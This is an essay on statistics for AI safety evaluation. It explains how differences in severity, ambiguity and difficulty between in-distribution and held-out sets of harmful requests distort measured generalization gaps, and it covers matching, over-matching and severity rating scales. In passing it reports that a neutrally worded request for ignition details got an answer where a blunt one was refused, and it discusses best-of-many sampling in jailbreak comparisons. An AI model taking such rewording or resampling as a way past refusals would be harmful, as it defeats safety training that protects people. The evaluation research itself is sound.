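# Matching difficulty and harm severity between in-distribution and held-out safety sets

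## What a generalization gap is and how the make-up of test sets distorts it

A large language model starts as a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. It has not yet been trained to decline any requests. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests while staying useful on harmless ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most popular method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model first learns to imitate human answers. A separate reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers,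 one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe one more probable.

Safety training data contain a finite number of requests, and users will send others. Safety training generalizes if the model also refuses harmful requests unlike the ones it trained on.

Researchers test this with two sets of requests. The in-distribution set comes from the same source as the safety training data, though the model never trained on those requests. The held-out set differs from the training data in some chosen respect, such as harm category, language or format. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) deleted every training example on four randomly chosen risk topics, then tested its detector of unsafe prompts on those topics. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained on a cleaned mixture of two preference datasets and tested on AdvBench, SorryBench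 and HEx-PHI, three outside collections of harmful requests.

The harmful-response rate of a set is the share of its harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a person or another model. The raw gap is the rate on the held-out set minus the rate on the in-distribution set. Work on reasoning tasks subtracts in the opposite order because it uses accuracy, which counts successes rather than failures. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), for instance, defines the gap as in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. People usually read a raw gap near zero as a sign that the training generalized, and a large positive gap as a sign that the model learned something narrower than refusing harmful requests.

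The subtraction only makes sense if both sides use the same measure and the same judge, and published work often doesn't meet this condition. Kumar and colleagues report how often the model finds the safe answer of a pair more probable than the unsafe one on their in-distribution set (88.9% for a Llama model after standard DPO), but they report harmful-response rates on the outside benchmarks. Chittepu and colleagues use a trained cost model to score safety on test prompts from BeaverTails, the source of their training data, but have GPT-4o-mini pick the less harmful of two answers on HarmBench, an outside benchmark. Neither pair of results yields a raw gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) criticizes the wider literature for the same problem, since harm taxonomies, prompts and judges vary from one benchmark to the next.

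### Confounds

Even when the measure and the judge are the same for both sets, the sets may contain different kinds of request. The raw gap then has a confound, which is something that differs between the two groups and also affects the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for the effect under study. For example, if the held-out set contains milder requests, and the model answers mild requests more often regardless of which set they are in, the raw gap grows without any failure of generalization.

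*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that guards, separate classifiers that screen requests, flagged a larger share of the requests a model refused than of those it answered. Severity could explain this pattern if the model answered the mild requests and the guards flagged the severe ones. To check, the researchers split the requests into eight groups by harm category. Pooled over four guards, the ratio of the flag rate for refused requests to the rate for answered ones stayed above one in every group, from 1.13 to 1.88. Differences between categories therefore can't fully explain the pattern, though severity can still vary within a category.

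Keeping the test requests out of training does not remove confounds. Chittepu and colleagues call HarmBench a "clean held-out evaluation" because they used none of its data to train or select a model. That rules out leakage, but HarmBench requests may still differ from BeaverTails requests in severity or wording. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), a study of classifiers that judge whether a response is safe, shows how much the kind of request can matter. The researchers built simple classifiers that saw only the prompt. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, these reached an AUC of 0.741 to 0.831. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) When every safe response was paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, the AUC fell to exactly 0.5. Much of what seemed to be information about the responses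 was therefore available from the prompts alone.

### Severity, ambiguity, clarity of malice and difficulty

Four properties of a request matter most here. Severity is how bad the outcome would be if someone got the requested answer and used it. Ambiguity is how much reasonable raters would disagree about whether a model should refuse. Clarity of malice is how plainly the wording shows an intent to harm. Difficulty is how likely the request is to get a harmful answer from a stated reference model or group of models.

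It is tempting to treat these as one scale running from harmless to dreadful, but they come apart easily:

- "Tell me how to build a bomb that will kill everyone in my office." The severity is extreme and the malice is plain. It is probably an easy request to refuse, since almost every word is a cue.
- "Help me write a text that will make my little sister cry." The malice is just as plain and the damage is small.
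- "How many of my grandmother's heart tablets would kill an adult?" A life may be at stake, yet a frightened relative and a poisoner could use the same words, so raters will disagree about refusing.
- "Write ten reviews of my café as ten different customers." Little harm follows, and a model may well comply because hardly anything in the wording marks the request as one to refuse. Low severity, high difficulty.

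The available figures fit this picture. After standard DPO, the three models of Kumar and colleagues gave harmful answers to 0.0% of requests about child sexual abuse, 42.3% of requests for unqualified professional advice, and 51.8% of requests in a leftover category, "other / not clearly harmful". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models did not comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialized advice. Harm categories are only a rough stand-in for severity, and the worst categories also tend to contain the most blatant requests, so we can't tell from these numbers whether severity or blatancy makes a request easy to refuse. The rate for the leftover category is also hard to interpret because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, some "harmful" benchmark prompts are not really harmful,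 and a high rate on those is not much of a failure.

Difficulty should be measured against a named reference model because results vary so much between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on identical prompts about biological research ranged from 0.6% for some models to 94.9% for another. Which test set is harder also depends on the detector used to flag harmful prompts. In *HoloAegis* (2026), the HoloAegis detector reached an AUC of 0.987 on HarmBench, whose requests are mostly blunt commands, but 0.625 on XSTest, where the distinction between safe and unsafe depends on context. The WildGuard detector scored 0.789 on HarmBench and 0.982 on XSTest. An untuned base model is a natural reference because it has had no safety training.

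### Shares and rates

Call a group of requests with the same level of severity, intent or difficulty a stratum. If stratum $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of a set, and the model's harmful-response rate within it is $r_k$, then the rate for the whole set is

$$R = \sum_k s_k r_k .$$

In the evaluation data of Kumar and colleagues, the strata are harm categories, and each category's contribution to the total is its share of the prompts times its rate. The twelve contributions sum to about 21.6%. Illegal activity makes up 24.8% of the prompts and has a rate of 21.6%, so it adds 5.4 points. Hate, harassment and violence adds only 1.2 points (17.3% of prompts, a rate of 7.1%). The leftover category of "not clearly harmful" prompts adds 2.3 points, nearly twice as much, from just 4.4% of the prompts. An evaluation set with more of these prompts would give a worse result for the same models.

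The raw gap is the difference between two such sums. It can arise because the rates differ, meaning that the model gives harmful answers more often to held-out requests than to in-distribution requests of the same kind. Claims about generalization concern this difference in rates. But a gap can also arise because the shares differ, with one set containing more of the requests that the model answers badly anyway.

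In an invented example, raters sort 1,000 harmful requests from each set by severity, and the tuned model (the model after the safety training under test) receives all of them.

| Severity | In-distribution: requests | Rate | Harmful answers | Held-out: requests | Rate | Harmful answers | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20% | 40 | 600 | 24% | 144 | 4 points |
| Medium | 300 | 8% | 24 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 2 points |
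| High | 500 | 2% | 10 | 100 | 3% | 3 | 1 point |
| All | 1,000 | 7.4% | 74 | 1,000 | 17.7% | 177 | 10.3 points |

The model gives harmful answers more than twice as often on the held-out set, a raw gap of 10.3 points, but no stratum differs by more than 4 points. The bottom row alone therefore overstates how much unfamiliar requests raise the rate of harmful answers. The held-out set has 400 more low-severity requests than the in-distribution set, and even at the in-distribution rate of 20%, those alone would add 80 harmful answers.

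The model in the example does fail to generalize to some extent, since it does slightly worse in every stratum. But if both sets had the same mix of severities, the gap would be a weighted average of 4, 2 and 1 points, so it could not exceed 4 whatever the mix. Standardization gives the exact gap by recomputing both totals for one shared mix. Researchers can also hold properties other than severity equal, and which one they should choose depends on the claim they want to make.

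The same mistake is easy to make with real results. Kumar and colleagues group their harm categories by how often they occur in the training data. After standard DPO, the harmful-response rate is 29.7% on categories that each make up under 5% of training and 16.5% on the rest. Thin training coverage may explain this gap, but the categories also differ in kind. Child sexual abuse is the rarest category in training (0.9%) and has the lowest rate, while the leftover category makes up 10.6% of training and has the highest. Kumar and colleagues mainly use the split to compare two training methods on the same prompts, and the make-up of the set does not bias that comparison towards either method.

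*aiXamine* (2026) defines a "generalization gap" as the difference between a model's best and worst category within a test. It reports an average gap of 47.0 points for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing) and likens current alignment methods to overfitting. But the calculation doesn't involve a training set. If the categories differ in difficulty, the gap would be wide even for a model whose safety training generalized perfectly.

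The make-up of the sets can also hide a gap. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that one fixed safety filter, Llama Guard 4, left harmful-response rates of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails. If a researcher trains on BeaverTails data and uses the other two as held-out sets, the in-distribution set is by far the hardest, at least for this filter. A model could then do worse on held-out requests of every kind than on in-distribution requests of the same kind, and still show a raw gap of zero or below.

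### The Aegis and HarmBench drops

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports cross-dataset tests that, as is usual, use unmatched sets. Its system, HERALD, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt to flag the prompt as harmful or not. Performance is measured by F1, where higher is better.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags:

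$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Mohammad and Bayazıt report macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

HERALD's main experiments use WildGuardMix, a labelled collection of prompts, as training data. Its cross-dataset tests use either Aegis alone or HarmBench alone for training, and other sets for testing. The paper reports that F1 in these tests "drops by 4–8 points relative to in-distribution results", but its tables give a wider range. The table below covers the three language models whose activations HERALD reads. Each cell has the reference score, the cross-dataset score and the drop.

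| Training set → test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis → HarmBench | 97.6, 84.9 (12.7) | 97.9, 85.2 (12.7) | 97.4, 88.6 (8.8) |
| Aegis → XSTest | 93.7, 83.8 (9.9) | 94.9, 84.1 (10.8) | 95.8, 87.3 (8.5) |
| HarmBench → Aegis | 84.1, 79.9 (4.2) | 85.7, 80.4 (5.3) | 88.7, 85.2 (3.5) |
| HarmBench → WildGuardMix | 86.3, 80.1 (6.2) | 86.7, 80.8 (5.9) | 87.9, 85.9 (2.0) |

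Only four of the twelve drops lie between 4 and 8 points. All six of the drops after training on Aegis are larger.

The bigger problem is the reference score. In the Aegis → HarmBench row, the reference is the HarmBench score of the detector trained on WildGuardMix, which was not trained on HarmBench either. "In-distribution" would normally mean a detector trained and tested on Aegis, or perhaps one trained and tested on HarmBench. The reference detector is tested on prompts from its own training source only in the last row.

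An advantage of this design is that both scores in a cell come from the same test prompts, so the make-up of the test set can't produce the drop. But the training data change in every respect at once. The drop could mean that the detector fails to carry over what it learned, or that it had less to learn from because the Aegis data are fewer, narrower or noisier than WildGuardMix. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* changes much less, since it deletes a few topics from one training set and retests on those topics.

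When one detector is compared across test sets, differences in difficulty between the sets can look like generalization gaps. The Llama version of HERALD, trained on WildGuardMix, scores 86.3 on the WildGuardMix test prompts. On two sets it has never seen, it scores 97.6 (HarmBench) and 64.9 (ToxicChat). The 11.3-point gain and 21.4-point loss are far more likely to reflect how hard the sets are than how well the detector generalizes.

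F1 adds another distortion because precision falls when a larger share of the test set is harmless, even if the detector's true and false positive rates stay the same. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) warns that F1 is less meaningful on HarmBench because the HarmBench prompts used in the paper are all harmful.

Mohammad and Bayazıt offer two explanations for their detector's weak results on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. Those test sets may contain more implicit or context-dependent harm, or the training data, WildGuardMix, may under-represent their style. The reported scores fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require comparing the detector's results on implicit-harm prompts from ToxicChat with its results on implicit-harm prompts from WildGuardMix's test split.

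## Deciding what to hold equal

A researcher can hold severity, clarity of malice or difficulty equal between the two sets, or hold nothing equal, and each choice gives a different number from the same test results. The right number depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so the researcher has to decide that first.

Capability testing has the same problem. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. With the original task mix, one agent led another by 79.2% to 78.8%. When Huang gave every repository equal weight, the other agent led by 78.0% to 76.8%. Each result is correct for its own mix of tasks. The interval around each reweighted score is about 15 points wide, though, so neither lead means much.

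*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses "target substitution" to mean replacing a hard question with a different one that is easier to compute. Treating the raw gap as a measure of failed generalization is an example, because computing the raw gap takes two counts and a subtraction, while measuring generalization also requires rating every request.

The table lists three claims a researcher might want to make with the same held-out set. The last column continues the invented example and adds the assumption that, without the safety training, the model would give harmful answers to 45.0% of the held-out requests.

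| Claim | What to compare | What to hold equal | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal transfers to a new harm category | The tuned model's rates on the in-distribution and held-out sets | Severity, clarity of malice and difficulty | 7.4% and 9.3%, with only severity held equal |
| The model is safe on this population of requests | The tuned model's rate on a random sample of the population, and the highest acceptable rate | Nothing | 17.7% |
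| The training caused the transfer | The rates of the tuned model and of the same model without safety training, both on the held-out set | The requests, and everything about the models except the safety training | 45.0% without the training, 17.7% with it |

**Transfer to a new category.** Suppose the training data cover fraud and drug dealing, and the held-out set covers stalking. The category has to differ between the sets because the researcher wants to measure its effect. Other properties that affect the harmful-response rate should be the same. In the example, the in-distribution set is 20% low, 30% medium and 50% high severity. If the held-out set had that mix, its rate would be 0.2 × 24% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 3% = 9.3%, and the gap would shrink from 10.3 points to 1.9. Matching on clarity of malice and difficulty as well could then widen or narrow the gap. Matching on difficulty for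 a base model can't replace matching on severity and clarity of malice, since safety training may make a model sensitive to either in ways that the base model was not.

**Safety on a population.** A company about to release the model wants to know how often its users' harmful requests would succeed. If the held-out set is a random sample of those requests, the rate is 17.7%. Matching lowers the figure to 9.3% without any change in the model's answers, because the matched figure describes users who make severe requests five times as often as the company's users do.

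Getting a random sample is the hard part. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a perfect result on one distribution of requests places no limit on the harm rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two. All the harm could come from requests that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but 0.057 with the user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send. But presenting a HarmBench rate, raw or matched, as the rate for some group of users requires evidence linking the two distributions.

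Sample size matters too. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 independent requests still leaves a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate.

A low held-out rate does not show that the safety training produced it. The model may have learned to decline such requests earlier, for example from refusals in its instruction-tuning data. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes causal claims, which require a design that can identify the cause, from predictive claims, which require validation on the target they are about. To measure the training's effect, the researcher needs to know how the model would respond to the held-out requests without it. If the model would answer 45.0% of them harmfully, the training removed 27.3 points. If it would answer only 19.0% harmfully, the training removed 1.3 points, and the small matched gap would be little evidence that the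 training worked.

The comparison model should share the tuned model's base model and instruction tuning and lack only the safety training. The base model itself is a poor substitute because it might continue a harmful question with more questions instead of answering it, which looks like safety. Since both models receive the same requests, differences between test sets can't bias this comparison. Those differences do matter if the researcher wants to say how much of the training's effect carried over. Suppose the training cut the in-distribution rate from 60.0% to 7.4%, a fall of 52.6 points. If the held-out rate started at 45.0%, it had less room to fall, so a drop about half as large wouldn't necessarily mean that only half the effect carried over.

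### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out a general framework for comparing attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attacker gets a system to fulfil. The harmful-response rate is the simplest case, in which the attacker just asks. The framework treats the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three things:

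- The success criterion, $s$, which determines which responses count as harmful.
- The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, which determines how often each harmful request comes up.
- The conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

If the attacker gets one try per request, the underlying probability is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(P); P) = 1 \,\right],$$

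where $P$ is a request drawn from the goal distribution and $L(P)$ is the model's response. In practice the researcher can't observe $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly. A judge stands in for the success criterion, and a finite test set stands in for the goal distribution.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim in question. *Measurement validity* means that the observed rates are valid measurements of those probabilities. They also call coherence necessary, and illustrate this with a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The difference doesn't show which treatment is better, no matter how many patients take part.

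They find the same fault in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other generated only one. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. A researcher who sampled held-out requests ten times each and in-distribution requests once would create a gap in the same way.

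A researcher can keep the success criterion and the conditions the same for both sets, but the goal distributions still differ, partly on purpose (the new category) and partly by accident (the mix of severities). Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a similar problem, comparing one system's rates across risk areas such as adult content and hate. Current practice has no principled way to calibrate difficulty across areas, so one area may get a novice-level test and another a graduate-level test. They still accept the comparison if each set reflects the harmful requests that real users send in its area. The difference then shows which kind of request goes wrong more often in real use, but not that the system is inherently more vulnerable to it.

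That claim is about populations, so testing it doesn't require matching. Testing the transfer claim requires two goal distributions that differ only in category, and matching is one way to construct them. The matched gap therefore estimates a different quantity from the raw gap and shouldn't be read as a corrected version of it.

Even when the requests are matched, the measurements can be invalid. The same paper's audit found that some supposedly harmful prompts are not really harmful, and a judge may make more errors on one set than on the other. Using the same procedure for both sets doesn't guarantee validity and is sometimes the wrong choice. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which takes one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French. A held-out set in a new language is therefore an exception to the rule that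 both sets need the same judge. The definition of harm has to stay fixed, but a judge that handles French poorly should not score the French answers.

### Over-matching

Researchers over-match when they hold equal something that they should have left alone. The worst case is matching on the tuned model's own failures. In the invented example, this would go as follows:

1. The tuned model answers 1,000 requests from each set. It gives 74 harmful answers on the in-distribution set and 177 on the held-out set.
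2. The researcher labels a request "hard" if the tuned model answered it harmfully, and "easy" otherwise.
3. To give both sets the same mix, the researcher keeps 74 hard and 823 easy requests from each.
4. Both sets now have a harmful-response rate of 74 out of 897, or 8.2%, and the matched gap is exactly zero.

By definition, the rate is 100% among hard requests and 0% among easy ones, so the result would be zero for any model, however badly its training generalized.

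The reference models used to measure difficulty should never have trained on the safety data under test. Few people would score difficulty with the tuned model alone, but the problem is easy to miss when the tuned model is one of several whose scores are averaged, or when a reference model is a sibling trained on the same safety data. The sibling will probably fail on many of the same unfamiliar requests, so its difficulty scores will already include the failure to generalize. Matching on those scores pairs unfamiliar held-out requests with in-distribution requests that are hard for some other reason, which removes the shared failure from the measured gap.

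Matching also goes wrong when it removes the shift under study. Suppose a researcher trains a model only on low-severity requests to find out whether it will also refuse high-severity ones. If the researcher then matches on severity, the high-severity held-out requests have no in-distribution partners. If both sets also contain some medium-severity requests, only those can be matched, and they can't show whether refusal extends from low to high severity. In epidemiology, where this problem is well known, *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* explains that matching people on an exposure such as radiation makes its main effect impossible to estimate, because the exposure no longer varies between the groups.

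A third mistake, matching on a feature that doesn't influence the model, only wastes data. Suppose punctuation has no influence, but nearly all in-distribution requests end in a question mark and hardly any held-out requests do. Matching on punctuation would discard most of the requests and correct nothing. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, uses the word "overmatching" only for this case, where the matching variable is closely tied to the exposure but is not a strong risk factor for the outcome.

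Some medical warnings about over-matching don't apply directly to safety sets. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes a bias towards zero that grows as the matching variable becomes more closely tied to the exposure. But in a case-control study, researchers choose people according to whether they have the disease. An evaluator who selects requests before the model answers them does not select on the outcome in this way.

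### Categories that are severe by nature

Severity is tied to the category for some kinds of harm. If the training data cover fraud and drug dealing and the held-out category is chemical weapons, almost every held-out request will be highly severe. It is then unclear whether severity is a confounder to remove or part of the shift to the new category.

In an invented variant of the example, the held-out set contains 1,000 chemical-weapons requests, all of high severity, and the tuned model gives harmful answers to 5% of them. In the in-distribution set, it gives harmful answers to 7.4% of all requests but only 2% of the high-severity ones. The raw gap is therefore −2.4 points, which makes the model appear to do better on the new category, but with severity held equal the gap is +3 points.

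Both numbers are useful. The raw gap measures the whole effect of moving from the training categories to chemical weapons, including the effect of greater severity. The matched gap measures what remains when severity is held fixed, which is known in causal inference as a controlled direct effect. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), adjusting for a variable that lies between cause and outcome is appropriate when the direct effect is the target. The direct effect is the better target for the claim that refusal transfers to an unfamiliar category, because a model that refuses chemical-weapons requests only for their severity may have learned nothing that carries over to other new categories.

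*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for an in-between variable can enlarge or reverse an effect, although people often assume it can only shrink one. In the paper's simulated data, education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective route, and the estimate rises to 13 points. The chemical-weapons example has the same structure, because severity pushes the rate down and unfamiliarity pushes it up.

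Smit and colleagues also warn that adjusting for an in-between variable can introduce a new bias if something else affects both that variable and the outcome. Level of detail could be such a factor. A fraud request may get a high severity rating only if it includes a detailed plan, while even a vague request about nerve gas gets one. Matching on severity would then pair detailed fraud requests with vague weapons requests, and if the model answers detailed requests more readily, the matched gap would be too small. The researcher would have to hold level of detail equal as well.

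Sometimes the in-distribution set contains nothing as severe as the new category. The two sets then don't overlap in severity, and it is more honest to report the held-out rate by itself. Writing milder held-out requests to fill the gap would not help much, because they may be requests a model should answer, such as "What is nerve gas?" in the case of chemical weapons.

### Does matching hide the risk that matters?

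An obvious objection is that more harmful answers on the held-out set could harm people whether the cause is failed generalization or a different mix of requests. A developer who reports a gap of 1.9 points instead of 10.3 has made the model look better without making it safer.

The objection is right about a developer who reports only the matched gap. A developer can answer it by reporting both gaps and stating the claim each one supports. In the example, the raw gap supports the claim "harmful answers are 10.3 points more common on the held-out set as it stands", and the matched gap supports "with severity held equal at the in-distribution mix, they are 1.9 points more common". Kaur likewise recommends that every safety evaluation result appear alongside the claim it supports. Kaur also wants developers to register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance.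 That registration should include the list of properties to match on, since otherwise a developer could try several lists and publish the one that gives the smallest gap.

The raw gap is also not always a good guide to the risk that matters, because it counts every harmful answer equally. Only 3 of the harmful answers on the invented held-out set are to high-severity requests. The in-distribution set produced 10, despite its much lower overall rate, because it contains five times as many such requests. Someone worried mainly about grave harm should compare the two sets' rates for high-severity requests, although 3 harmful answers out of 100 such requests are too few to tell whether the rates differ.

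## Rating how severe the requested harm is

The invented example began with 2,000 requests that raters had sorted into low, medium and high severity. Matching reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 1.9, but that result depends on the sorting. If "high" meant something worse for the held-out requests than for the in-distribution ones, the two sets would look matched when they weren't.

### The rating procedure

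1. Write a rubric that defines each level and gives an anchor for it, meaning a sample request that clearly belongs there. On a three-level scale the anchors could be fake reviews for a café (low), breaking into a former partner's email (medium) and poisoning a town's water supply (high). Raters should assume that the person gets a complete answer and uses it.
2. Put the requests from both sets into one pool and shuffle them. People judge a request partly against the ones they have just read, so a fraud request can look trivial after thirty requests about explosives. Their standards also drift over days of work. Shuffling spreads both effects evenly across the sets.
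3. Hide the source of each request, and hide the model's answers too. Someone who has just seen the model refuse may rate the request as worse than it is.
4. Collect several ratings per request from people who work independently, and give every rater requests from both sets.
5. Calculate agreement separately for each set, before anyone settles the disagreements. A pooled figure can hide a held-out set on which the raters hardly agree at all.

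When the held-out set differs in language or format, raters can easily tell which set a request comes from. To hide the source, the researcher can show them an English translation or a plain restatement of every request in both sets. The restatement has to keep the original level of detail, because a general question about explosives and a request for exact quantities shouldn't get the same rating.

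Collecting several ratings per request gets expensive. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, saved money by having two annotators independently label only 571 of their 1,250 records. Two more reviewers helped settle disagreements, and one of the original annotators then labelled the other 679 records using the resulting guidance. This is a reasonable compromise, but the 679 labels reflect one person's habits. A researcher who does the same for matching should ensure that the single-rated requests come from both sets in equal proportion.

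### Published scales

Published severity scales rate different things. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) rates a question and its answer as one unit. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) rates the response. So does *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as is safe instead of either complying or refusing. Hu and colleagues rate the prompt and the response separately. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that combine text and images, rates the intent behind the request. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a benchmark on harms to disabled people, rates the prompt.

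| Source | What gets the rating | Levels | What separates the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Question and answer together | Minor, moderate, severe | How widely the harm spreads, and whether recovery takes no outside help, government or professional help, or national or international resources |
| Yin and colleagues | Response | 0 (safe) to 4 | A separate rubric for each of 11 topics, built on seven dimensions such as how actionable the instructions are and whether the target is a person or a group |
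| Hu and colleagues | Prompt and response, separately | Safe, low, medium, high | Microsoft's Azure content rules for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm text |
| Shi and colleagues | Intent behind the request | 0 (benign) to 10 | Reversible harm (1–3), irreversible but not lethal harm (4–6), lethal or catastrophic harm (7–10) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Response | Any value from 1 (compliant) down to 0 | How severe a policy violation is, and how definite |
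| Kim and colleagues | Prompt | Mild, moderate, severe, on three dimensions | Time to respond, legal consequence, harm to the person |

The scale in *MME-Safety* is closest to severity as defined here, because it rates the outcome if the request succeeds. The levels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* also describe outcomes, and researchers could apply them to requests alone, since Ji and colleagues used them to have a language model write prompts ranging from minor to severe. But the two scales can give different ratings. Shi and colleagues would rate a request for help with killing one person at 7 or above, because the outcome is lethal. Ji and colleagues mostly reserve their top level for harm to groups and rate severe harm to an individual as moderate. If the in-distribution set is full of threats to individuals and the held-out set is full of threats to groups, the sets will be equally severe on the *MME-Safety*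 scale but not on the *PKU-SafeRLHF* scale.

Judging from the examples that Hu and colleagues print, the level on the Azure-derived scale depends largely on how explicit and detailed the text is. An ableist insult gets the highest hate level although it doesn't ask for anything. On such a scale, a question about how many heart tablets would kill an adult could score lower than a gory but harmless sentence from a horror story. That makes sense for filtering text, but a rubric for matching requests has to be based on consequences.

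The OpenAI score isn't a pure severity scale either, because it also reflects how clear the violation is. Severe or definite violations get 0, and borderline, minor ones get intermediate scores, so a mild but unmistakable violation can get the same score as a severe one. This isn't a problem for Yuan and colleagues' purpose, which is to multiply the score by a helpfulness score to get the training reward.

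Kim and colleagues deliberately keep their three dimensions separate. They point out that dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequence, while denying someone the right to vote may pose no immediate physical danger. Adding the dimensions could give these two harms the same total. A researcher who wants a single number for matching should choose the dimension that fits the claim, or match on all three if both sets are large enough.

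A scale with more levels also has fewer requests at each level. Shi and colleagues score from 0 to 10 but group the scores into three bands when they report results, and most matched comparisons would have to do the same.

On any scale, rewording a request without changing what it asks for should not change its severity. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical figures on remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the blunter one. A rater should give both the same severity, because the information and its possible uses are the same. Raters who score the blunter prompt higher are unknowingly rating how clearly it shows malice.

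### Requests and responses

Yin and colleagues use the question of how to build a bomb to show how much responses to one request can vary. A model might refuse, explain why bombs are illegal, outline the general process, give step-by-step guidance, or even add encouragement and a link to the materials. The request is equally severe in all five cases, but the severity of the response varies and is part of what the safety test is meant to measure.

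Matching must therefore use only the severity of the request, because matching on the severity of the tuned model's responses would be another way of matching on the model's own failures.

The labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* are less obviously unsuitable, since the answers come from other models. But each label rates a question and answer together, so it still depends partly on what those models said. If a model gave a useless answer to a very harmful question, the label will understate the severity of the question.

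Hu and colleagues measured how often the severity of a response differs from the severity of its prompt. Annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts covering every combination of four harm categories and four severity levels, with 396 safe, 236 low, 274 medium and 344 high prompts. The researchers sent each prompt to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filtering switched off, and annotators then labelled the responses without reference to the prompt's label. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

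The 36% overstates the problem because 364 of the 447 ties were safe answers to safe prompts, where a less severe response was impossible. Among the 854 prompts with some harmful content, the response was less severe 89% of the time. Severity was high for 344 prompts but only 7 responses. A researcher who used response labels in place of request labels would conclude that hardly any of these requests were severe.

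In most of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested. For example, one prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, which annotators rated safe. The response described how it crushed fingers and broke bones, which they rated medium. In 8 cases, the prompt was already harmful and the response was more severe. For a test of refusal, the thumbscrew case is a reminder to check what the judge counts as a harmful answer, because a historical explanation can contain violent detail without helping anyone do harm.

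### How much severity matters

In the invented example, the harmful-response rate falls steeply as severity rises. Real data show weaker and less regular relationships.

Across the 17 models that Shi and colleagues tested, the harmful rate was 30.6% for requests in the lowest band of harm, 23.2% in the middle band and 23.7% in the highest. At these rates, the invented in-distribution set (20% low, 30% medium, 50% high) would have a harmful rate of 24.9%, and the invented held-out set (60% low, 30% medium, 10% high) would have a rate of 27.7%. The difference in severity mix alone would create a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 7.2 points under the invented in-distribution rates.

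Kim and colleagues tested three models on 175 prompts and found almost no relationship between how harmful raters judged a prompt to be and whether the response did harm. The raters' scores explained about 1% of the variation. The pattern also wasn't monotonic: prompts with an average score of 3.8 out of 5 led to harmful responses 51% of the time, and prompts with the maximum score of 5 only 17% of the time. This result may not carry over to requests for help with crimes, because many of the prompts are ordinary questions from disabled users and the harm in the answers is often subtle, such as a stereotype or bad advice.

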